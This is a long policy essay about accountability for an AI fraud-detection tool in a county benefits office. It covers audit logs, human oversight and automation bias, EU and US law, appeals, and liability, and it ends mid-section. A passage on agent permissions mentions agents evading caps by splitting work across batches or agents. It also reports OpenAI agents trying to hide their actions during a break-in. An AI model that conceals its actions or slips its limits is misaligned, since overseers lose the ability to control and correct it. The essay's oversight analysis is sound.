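Keeping these records would take little computing time or storage. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding records to a simple, unprotected list, but still handled about 44,600 records a second on one processor core. If the county made eight records for each of 100,000 claims a year, recording them all would take about 18 seconds. At the 512 bytes per record that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, they would fill about 410 megabytes, not counting the scanned forms. Depositing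 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network, against $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Most of the expense would be staff time, because people have to decide what to record, connect three organisations' systems, and answer requests from claimants.

The hardest question is who should keep the record. The county is the natural choice because it makes the decision, holds most of the entries and is the only organisation in the chain that the claimant knows, but it is also the party she is accusing. Moving everything to the integrator would not help, because it may be at fault too, and Fujitsu was in much the same position. A public body that held every file would be more independent, but a single leak could expose the finances of every claimant in the country.

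A better arrangement is for the county to keep the files and send the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as the public audit office, every few minutes. The audit office would learn nothing about any claimant, and the county could not rewrite old records without being caught. A public blockchain could also store the fingerprints, and Bindschaedler and colleagues think it is most useful when the parties have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. A county and its claimants already have public institutions that can fill this role, so a blockchain seems unnecessary here. It makes more sense for a dispute between companies in different countries.

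A fingerprint can prove that a record existed but can't restore it. If the county loses its files, or deletes them and claims to have lost them, the audit office will have a number and nothing to compare it with. Somebody who does not report to the county's managers therefore needs to hold a second, encrypted copy. The claimant could also hold a copy of the record of her own case. If the county sent it to her on the day it suspended her payments, she would not need permission to see it later, and no official could change her copy.

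## Human authority over an AI system's decisions

The record of the claimant's case names a caseworker who had her file open for 25 seconds and chose "suspend". The county can use this record to prove that a person made the decision, but it would find it much harder to prove that the caseworker was in a position to decide otherwise.

### Four conditions

Human authority is a named person's real power to reject, change or stop what a system does. It depends on having time, information, competence and the power to change the result.

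The caseworker has power only if clearing a flag keeps the rent payments going, and has none if the payment system stops them as soon as the tool raises a flag. They have less power than the procedure suggests if agreeing with the tool takes one click but disagreeing takes a written reason and a supervisor's signature. Targets can also weaken their power if, for example, the county ranks its staff by files closed and each cleared flag lowers the caseworker's score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore lists as a design principle that overriding a system should not harm a person's career.

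The caseworker needs enough time to form a view of the file. They need the handwritten form, the tenancy record and information about the tool's known weaknesses, because a score of 84 alone gives them nothing to check. To be competent, they also need to know the benefit rules and how this particular tool goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people on cases where the system is known to be wrong, which seems more useful than a general warning to be careful.

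If one condition isn't met, meeting the others isn't enough. An experienced caseworker who has the whole file on the screen but no time to read it will probably do what the tool suggests. The caseworker then has no authority over the decision, even though the procedure complies with a rule that "a human reviews every flag."

### Two minutes per flag

The tool flags 5,850 of the county's 100,000 claims. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to read a file properly, reviewing them all takes 1,950 hours, about a year of full-time work. At two minutes each, it takes 195 hours, and at 25 seconds each, about 41 hours, or roughly a working week.

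In two minutes, a caseworker can read the score and the tool's short reason and glance at the form, but doesn't have time to compare the form with the tenancy record and last year's claim. This is unlikely to be a useful review.

A full-time job is a real expense for a small office, but 4,950 of the flagged households are honest. If the review caught every wrong flag, it would take about 24 minutes of staff time for each household that kept its rent money. A county that can't afford this should act on fewer flags instead of spending less time on each. With 650 hours available, for example, it could review 1,950 flags properly and let the rest have no effect on payments.

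Human review of a computer system's decisions can become very brief, as it did at the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system flagged requests for tests and procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches. At that rate, the reviews took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per case, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 13 doctors.

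Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine claims and that, because the checks happened after treatment, nobody was denied care. But a patient whose claim is refused after treatment still gets the bill. A doctor may add little to a simple comparison of codes, and if the list of acceptable tests was right, slower review might have changed few results. In that case, though, the company was making automated decisions and should have defended the list on that basis. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. A signature after 1.2 seconds can give the appearance of that review without the medical judgement.

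### What Articles 14 and 26 require

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the integrator to make human oversight of the fraud tool possible and the county to assign people to carry it out.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the integrator to supply the tool in a way that enables its overseers to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. The overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the tool. Under Article 26, the county must appoint competent, trained people with authority and give them the necessary support.

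| Condition | Integrator's duty | County's duty | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Provide ways to override and stop the tool | Give overseers authority | Whether disagreeing must be as easy as agreeing |
| Time | None stated | Give "necessary support" | How many minutes a review needs |
| Information | Make limits and outputs understandable | Monitor the tool | Whether overseers see the evidence for each flag |
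| Competence | Help overseers stay aware of automation bias | Choose and train suitable people | Whether anyone tests that the training works |

The largest gap is that the Act sets no minimum time for review. A court could reasonably decide that someone with 25 seconds per file lacks the necessary support, but the county would not know in advance how much time is enough. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not require the same check when a system flags a benefits claimant.

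*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions that an employer or its supplier can answer. These questions include when not to use the system, whether overseers can correct outputs outside a list of predefined exceptions, and how the system logs their overrides. They are better than a general promise of oversight because someone can check the answers. The county should add a question about how many files it expects each caseworker to close in a day.

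### How often people follow a wrong answer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected of them, and that the promise of oversight made it easier for governments to justify faulty systems. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and then submit its plan to public review.

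A mammogram experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 shows the size of the problem. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
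|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the county's caseworkers rejected wrong flags only as often as the least experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, about 980 of the 4,950 honest households would keep their money. Even at the most experienced group's rate, about 2,700 would still lose it. Mammograms and benefit claims are very different, so these figures are only an illustration. The experiment also made the AI seem perfect at first, whereas 85% of the county's flags are wrong. Telling caseworkers this would take little effort and would probably make them more sceptical.

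A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training prevents automation bias. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and diagnostic advice from a language model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received correct advice throughout, and the other half received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Being aware of automation bias, which Article 14 asks for, evidently doesn't remove it.

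Expertise in the task itself may better protect people from automation bias, the tendency to follow an AI too readily. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents at two levels of training judged invented breast-imaging cases. The more advanced residents had 0.09 times the odds of automation bias that the less advanced residents had. For example, if the less advanced residents showed the bias in half of cases, the more advanced would show it in about 8%. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

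Showing the AI's reasons is a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also finds that people defer more when an output is harder to check. This is a reason for the county to put the scanned form beside the flag, since a more fluent explanation from the tool could increase trust in wrong flags.

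*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people who had to judge a model's answers and knew that it was usually but not always right. Showing them arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but brought no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched a question online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they looked for confirmation. The paper also reanalysed earlier experiments with more hopeful results and found that reviewers had probably done well because they knew things the model did not.

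In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI. A caseworker who rereads the same form as an AI tool may therefore add little. Phoning the claimant about an unreadable answer gives the caseworker information the tool never had, and makes them much more likely to correct the tool.

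People don't always rely on an AI system's assessments when they have them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that collected patients' histories before their appointments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not (its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.57). This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments, but weaker evidence that they would have caught its errors, because similar notes can contain the same mistake.

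People can also ignore a tool too often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Megan Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits. A high rate of overrides therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers are right.

The county can test its own reviewers directly. It could add 50 honest claims that have been wrongly flagged to the queue, keep the test from affecting those payments, and count how many the caseworkers clear. The review is working fairly well on such cases if they clear 45, but not if they clear only ten. The county should also include some known false claims, because otherwise a caseworker who cleared everything would get a perfect score.

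### The moral crumple zone

When a review fails, the caseworker's name is on the record. The caseworker can then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a system that they could barely control, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

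One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, now flying by hand at high altitude, put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying, and they had to take over without reliable speed readings. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the pilots and gave too little weight to how the system had shaped their mistakes. The criminal case against the Uber safety driver in Arizona followed a similar pattern.

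The caseworker is in much the same position if the county demands sixty files a day and then blames them for failing to catch an incorrect flag. The organisation that decides the quota, staffing and screen design should be responsible for a failure those decisions made likely.

A developer or integrator that writes "a human must check the output" into its terms moves a task to somebody else. It should have to show that a competent person can do that task within a stated time, using the information the product displays. If the integrator finds in its own tests that a proper check takes 20 minutes, the county can plan for that or decline to buy the tool.

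In 2026, the California legislature passed AB 2575, which deals with part of this problem in medicine. The bill protects a health worker's choice about whether to override an AI tool that supports clinical decisions. It also prevents the tool's developer and deployer from using that choice as a defence when a patient sues over harm from the tool's output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Under the bill, a hospital could no longer defend itself against a claim by blaming the nurse who accepted a bad recommendation.

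Investigators may excuse reviewers too readily. A caseworker who has 20 minutes, the full file and the power to clear a flag, but confirms it without reading the file so they can leave early, deserves some of the blame. Checking the four conditions can help an investigator decide whether the fault lies with the reviewer, the employer or both.

### Dismissal and discipline in California

The caseworker may also be the subject of an automated decision. If the county were in California and used another tool to score its staff, and that tool recommended dismissing the caseworker for clearing too many flags, a new state law, SB 947, would cover the decision.

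Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a predecessor to SB 947 in October 2025. HR Dive reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have covered even harmless tools. He signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, as a union leader's statement in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) confirms. The law's duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

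Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output. The employer must then tell the worker that it used such a system and, on request, describe the worker's data that it used. Tobey and colleagues note that no other American state had banned sole reliance. The law also forbids employers to use such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

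An employer can easily satisfy a ban on sole reliance by having a person click to approve the system's output, a weakness Green criticized in similar rules. The duty to corroborate is stronger because it requires support beyond the system's score. Under an earlier version, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, a human reviewer had to investigate independently and could use evidence such as personnel files, the worker's own output and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer could not corroborate the system's output, the employer could not use it.

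The same model seems right for the benefits tool. A manager who reads twenty of the caseworker's cleared files can find out whether the caseworker was careless or was right more often than the fraud tool. Without such evidence, caseworkers throughout the office would learn from the scoring tool to stop clearing flags, and they would lose their power to overrule the fraud tool even though no rule had changed.

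### Approval before an agent acts

All these forms of review depend on a decision being able to wait for a person. An AI agent working through a backlog may finish before anyone has read the first file. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervising autonomous AI after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage risk.

Suppose an agent misreads a new version of the claim form and suspends 20 payments a minute. A supervisor notices and stops it after 15 minutes, which is quick by office standards, but 300 households have had their payments suspended. If the payment system had blocked further suspensions until a caseworker confirmed the first ten, the mistake would have affected only ten households.

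The county therefore has to exercise most of its authority in advance, by deciding what the agent may do alone:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read a claimant's file | The agent may do this alone |
| Draft a letter to the claimant | The agent drafts, and a caseworker sends |
| Email the landlord | A caseworker approves the exact message and recipient |
| Suspend a payment | A caseworker approves each case after contacting the claimant |
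| Change its own permissions | Never |

These limits have to be in software that the agent can't alter, because it can disregard an instruction in its prompt. Recital 73 of the AI Act, which explains the law's aims but isn't binding on its own, calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" (quoted from Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page). The limits should also apply to totals, because a cap of ten suspensions per batch doesn't limit the total if the agent can start a new batch or pass the work to a second agent with its own cap.

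Asking for approval too often brings back the problem of the two-minute review. If the agent sends a caseworker 400 requests a day, reviewing each for even one minute takes nearly seven hours, and the caseworker will soon approve them without reading. The county should require approval only for actions that could hurt someone or can't be undone, such as telling a landlord about a suspicion of fraud. For those, the caseworker should see the message itself, since the agent's summary might leave out something important.

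Limits on permissions also need some protection against evasion by the model. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. It would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, and would treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Under this code, an agent that cleared the whole backlog by evading its cap would have failed the task. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, called the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents had at times tried to hide what they were doing, "a warning shot".

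In *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, Woollacott (2026) reports that the code was only a draft and that Microsoft was not yet training models on it. The company opened a six-week consultation and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year, which would guide its models from 2027. In *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, Tilo (2026) quotes Microsoft's statement that monitoring, deployment controls and incident response operate alongside the code.

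Training makes a behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it, so the county's limits should hold even if the model ignores its training. A model that accepts shutdown is also of little use if nobody on duty is allowed to order one. A caseworker who sees payments stopping for no good reason should be able to halt the agent without first finding a manager. The payments it suspended should then resume automatically and continue until somebody has checked them.

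## Appeal against a decision made with AI

The power to stop a system helps the claimant only if someone at the county notices that it has gone wrong. If nobody does, she has to point out the mistake herself. An appeal is her right to have someone with the power to change the decision reconsider it and correct any mistake. She also knows things that aren't in the file, such as what she meant by an answer the tool couldn't read.

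### The seven parts of an appeal

A right of appeal has several parts, and losing any one of them can make the others useless.

| Part | What the claimant needs | What happens if only this part is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter telling her that the county has stopped her rent support and used a tool to decide | She finds out from her landlord, after the time for appealing has run out |
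| Reasons | "The tool could not read your answer about who lives with you" | She sends proof of her income, which nobody had questioned |
| Access to data | Her scanned form, the score of 84 and her tenancy record | She can't see that the tool misread a number |
| Correction | A corrected answer in the county's files | She wins, and the tool flags her again next month |
| Review | An official who can restart the payments | A clerk agrees with her but can't do anything about it |
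| Deadline | A date by which the county must decide | Her appeal waits in a queue |
| Relief while waiting | Rent payments until the decision | She wins after her landlord has evicted her |

Requiring the county to keep paying a claimant during her appeal also gives it a reason to decide quickly, because it would lose no money by delaying if the payments stopped instead. The drawback is that people with false claims can also appeal and collect money in the meantime. But the tool flags 4,950 honest households and only 900 false claims, and the county can try to recover the money from the 900 later.

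In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution requires a state to offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, because someone entitled to them might have nothing to live on while challenging the decision. Six years later, the court declined to extend the rule to disability benefits, partly because they don't depend on financial need. Rent support for poor tenants seems closer to welfare payments.

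### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency looked for fraud with MiDAS, a conventional software system that compared records, such as a worker's stated earnings and an employer's figures. MiDAS could make a finding of fraud without anyone reading the case. It sent people a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using once their benefits ended. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system could treat them as having committed fraud. They had 30 days to appeal against the finding, which many had never seen. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

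The agency later reviewed these findings and reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the system had made alone, or about 34,000. It also reversed 44% of another 22,589 that a person had helped make. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't show how much the human reviewers helped. Even so, a 44% error rate is terrible for accusations of fraud. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit brought by people it had falsely accused.

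Michigan had a right of appeal throughout, but it failed mainly because the state gave poor notice, and people can't contest a finding they don't know about.

### What EU law gives the claimant

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the result, give their side and have a human intervene. A benefits office would normally rely on a law instead. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them, so a claimant's rights could depend on which country she lives in.

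The county could argue that its decision wasn't "solely" automated because a caseworker clicked "suspend". The EU's Court of Justice limited this defense in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could have said it didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA could have said it hadn't made the decision.

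The same reasoning may apply to the fraud tool. If caseworkers almost always follow the flag, the score largely determines the outcome, even if a caseworker formally makes the decision.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, rated her as a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not, because she couldn't use it. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides what the customer can see.

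Rerunning the claimant's form as a typed copy could give her this kind of explanation, if the county had kept the right records. If the typed copy scored much lower, she would know what to challenge.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help, so it avoids the argument about whether a decision was "solely" automated. But it depends on the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027, so it will probably be of little use before then. It also entitles the claimant only to an explanation, so she would have to look elsewhere for a reviewer, a deadline or payment of her rent money.

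### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block the original law. The company and the state's attorney general jointly asked a federal court to halt enforcement, and the court agreed on 27 April 2026, according to the National Law Review. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The replacement removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the lawsuit, which made many of xAI's claims moot.

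The replacement also dropped compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and the duty of reasonable care, as the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains. Under the old law, a deployer would have had to look for harm in advance. The new law relies much more on people coming forward after a bad decision, so it matters more whether their appeals work.

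The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new duties, which begin on 1 January 2027. They apply when a tool "materially influences" a decision about housing, jobs, credit, public benefits or certain other important matters. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool and explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision. People can ask for their data, correct factual errors and request a human review. They get no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give an organisation 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

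The act entitles people to a "meaningful" human review only as far as this is commercially reasonable. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed details:

- The reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did.
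- The reviewer needs relevant training, freedom from pressure by senior managers and protection from retaliation.
- No automated decision tool may assist the review.
- The deployer must acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45.
- The deployer must suspend the adverse decision in the meantime, "where possible".
- The answer must give reasons specific to the person's evidence.

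The draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need. Its examples treat housing as such a need. The deployer can rebut the presumption only with evidence.

These rules are good on the whole and cover all seven parts of an appeal, but the time limits are too long for someone who has lost her rent money. The county could take 30 days to explain its decision and 45 to review it, so even if the claimant appealed at once, she could wait 75 days, longer than the two months she went without support in the original example. Her protection therefore depends heavily on what "where possible" means.

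One of the draft's own examples has another weakness. A shop's tool refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the tool worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low. That seems fine for a simple cut-off, but the fraud tool can also be working as its makers intended when it treats an unreadable answer as suspicious. A reviewer who checked only for a malfunction would uphold the wrong decision. Under another part of the draft, reviewers are to consider new evidence if the tool used the wrong factors or lacked important information, and the claimant would need the county to apply that part.

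### The dispute over Colorado's rules

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, thinks the August draft goes well beyond the act, which it reads as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The Chamber's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) argues that small firms may not have an independent reviewer, and that banning automated help would make reviews slow and expensive. The Chamber also wants a definition of "basic human need" and a way to extend the 45 days in complex cases.

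Some of these objections are sound. The draft describes a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, but Crenshaw is right that a reviewer who confirms a correct decision may have done the job just as well. The ban on automated help is also broader than it needs to be. A reviewer who asks a second tool whether the claimant is lying may defer to its answer, but using software to find the claimant's tenancy record doesn't carry that risk. The rule could distinguish between these uses.

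Crenshaw's objection to suspending adverse decisions is strongest when someone is applying for something new. A lender can't easily suspend a refusal without making the loan. Continuing a payment that someone already receives is much simpler, and stopping it by mistake usually does more harm. A rule could require suspension in cases like the claimant's and exempt new applications.

Another argument concerns which decisions the act covers. The department's revised draft, published on 6 October, presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if the tool's output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion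 independently.

That is true, but the deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The county can prove what its caseworker did far more easily than the claimant can. Records of 20 minutes of work and a phone call would be a good rebuttal, but if the records show only 25 seconds of work, the presumption is probably right.

SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, wants the rules to state that sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. For the fraud tool, this would be reasonable if a flag only led a caseworker to phone the claimant. But the county describes its tool the same way, and payments stop before the review. An exemption based on that description would deprive the claimant of the explanation and the appeal. The exemption should depend on what happens to people between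 the flag and the review.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has the opposite concern. In July, EPIC (2026) asked for rules that would close loopholes in the act. In October, it called the proposed rules a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of them "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. The limits on enforcement partly support this worry. A deployer that ignores a request for review may face no consequence unless the attorney general takes up the case, and even then it may get 60 days to comply.

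The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives a deadline of 1 January 2027 for adopting final rules, the day the act takes effect. Business groups asked for more time before the October draft and again at the hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw reports that in its cover letter to that draft, the department had offered only a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations came into compliance. That focus gives honest deployers time to adjust, but makes it less likely that anyone will act for a claimant whose county is merely careless.

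### California's rules of the same date

California's new rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They would not help the claimant, because they do not cover public benefits and apply only to businesses above certain thresholds. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business is covered if it has annual revenue above about $28 million, handles the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. Colorado has no such exclusion for small organisations.

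A covered business must let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions tools that work as intended and do not discriminate unlawfully. People can also find out how the system used their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output.

The rules apply only if a tool makes the decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A large landlord whose staff spent 25 seconds on each rejected tenant would probably fail this test, so those tenants would keep their right of appeal.

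This sensibly rewards companies for good review, but even a careful reviewer makes mistakes, and a tenant can't easily tell from outside how carefully someone read the application. Colorado's approach is better here because a person can still ask for another review when a human was involved in the first decision.

### What reversed appeals reveal about errors

People often misread statistics on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that these insurers wholly or partly denied about 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly overturned about 81% of the denials that were appealed. The figures cover all denials,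 whether or not the insurer used AI.

We can't tell from appeals alone what share of all denials were wrong, because most denials were never appealed. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 115 led to an appeal, and 93 of those appeals (81%) succeeded. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if the other 885 were all correct, to almost 98%, if they were all wrong.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But some people with strong cases are too ill, too busy or too poorly informed to appeal. An appeal may also succeed because a doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, in which case the original denial may have been reasonable.

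A random sample of denials avoids the problem of who chooses to appeal. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of such a sample, drawn from denials by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests for approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. The year is different and the test is narrower than in an appeal, but 13% is so far below the 81% reversal rate that the latter looks like a very poor guide to how often denials are wrong.

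A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in 2023 alleged that an algorithm the insurer used to predict how long patients needed care had an error rate of 90%, because more than 90% of the denials people appealed were reversed. This confuses the reversal rate among appeals with the error rate across all denials. The lawsuit also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed, which would mean that successful appeals accounted for fewer than one in 500 denials. The tool may still have been very inaccurate, but finding out would require checking denials that nobody appealed. UnitedHealth has denied that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions.

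### Correcting the cases nobody appealed

Suppose the county stops payments to all 4,950 honest households that the tool flags, and 10% of them appeal successfully. That restores support to 495 households and leaves 4,455 errors uncorrected. The county could truthfully report that it had corrected every mistake anyone had proved to it. If each of the remaining households had lost $640, the county would still have kept about $2.9 million that it owed them.

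More people would appeal if the letters were clearer and the forms shorter, but even a 50% success rate would leave 2,475 households without their money. An appeal system that helps only those who use it will tend to leave out people who are ill, read poorly or fear trouble with the authorities, because they may be among the least likely to appeal.

After a successful appeal, the county should therefore also look for others in the same position. The reviewer would record why the decision was wrong. If several appeals succeed because the tool misread handwriting, the county can find every flagged claim with a handwritten form. If there are 2,000, it could restart those payments at once and then check the files, which would take about 670 hours at 20 minutes each. It should also tell the integrator, because other counties use the same tool.

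Michigan did something similar when it reviewed tens of thousands of past fraud findings, including ones that nobody had appealed, but only after people had sued. By then, many had lost wages and tax refunds. Colorado's August draft lets a reviewer correct a faulty tool and run the decision again for the person who complained, but its section on human review doesn't require the deployer to reopen anyone else's case.

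Such a duty requires care because one reversal may depend on facts peculiar to one household, and reopening thousands of files each time would take staff away from other appeals. After a few reversals with the same apparent cause, the county could instead check a sample of 100 similar cases and reopen the rest if many in the sample were wrong.

The duty also gives officials a reason to reject the first appeal. If admitting one mistake could mean repaying 2,000 households, a manager may prefer to uphold the decision, or to settle quietly without recording the cause. The person deciding the appeal should therefore not be responsible for the budget. An outside body, such as the public audit office, should see the reasons for all reversals and settlements and be able to order the sample itself.

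The other households should not have to apply for the correction. The county already knows who they are and how much it withheld, so it can send them the money with a letter explaining the mistake.

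## Who pays when several parties contributed to a harm

Repaying the withheld rent may not put the claimant back where she was. If her landlord evicted her in the second month and she spent $10,000 on a hostel, a removal van and higher rent elsewhere, she bears that loss unless someone else compensates her.

The duty to compensate the person harmed is separate from the duty to prevent the harm. If a county skips its checks on an AI tool and the tool happens to make no mistakes, the county has failed in its duty of prevention but owes nobody compensation. Conversely, the law can make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented at reasonable cost, because the company, unlike the claimant, can insure itself or spread the loss over its customers. Lawmakers should assign prevention to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, but when they assign compensation they also have to consider who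 will have the money.

### One loss and two contributors

Suppose the integrator's tool treated her unreadable answer as suspicious, and the county stopped her payments without phoning her. A court judges the county 60% responsible and the integrator 40%.

Under fault liability, a party pays only if it was careless and its carelessness caused the loss. If the integrator had tested handwritten forms as thoroughly as a reasonable company would, it would owe nothing and the county would pay the whole $10,000. If both had been careful, the claimant would get nothing. Using an AI agent does not remove the need to prove fault. Reed and colleagues point out that, whether an AI agent is treated like a human agent or like a machine, the law holds people liable only to the extent that they could foresee a failure and take precautions.

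Under strict liability, a party pays even if it was careful. Someone injured by a product must still show that it was defective and that the defect caused the loss. But they do not have to argue about how much testing was reasonable, an argument the company is much better equipped to win.

When both parties are liable, the amount the claimant can collect from each depends on the type of liability. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $10,000 from either one. If the county pays it all, it can then recover the integrator's $4,000 share through what lawyers call contribution or recourse.

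| Rule | Integrator's finances | She receives | County's final bill | Integrator's final bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Solvent | $10,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Joint and several | Solvent | $10,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Several | Bankrupt, no assets | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several | Bankrupt, no assets | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

If every party can pay, each ends up paying the same amount under either rule, though joint liability saves the injured person a second lawsuit. The choice of rule matters much more when one party has no money, because someone else has to bear the $4,000 it can't pay.

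### What the EU's new product rules cover

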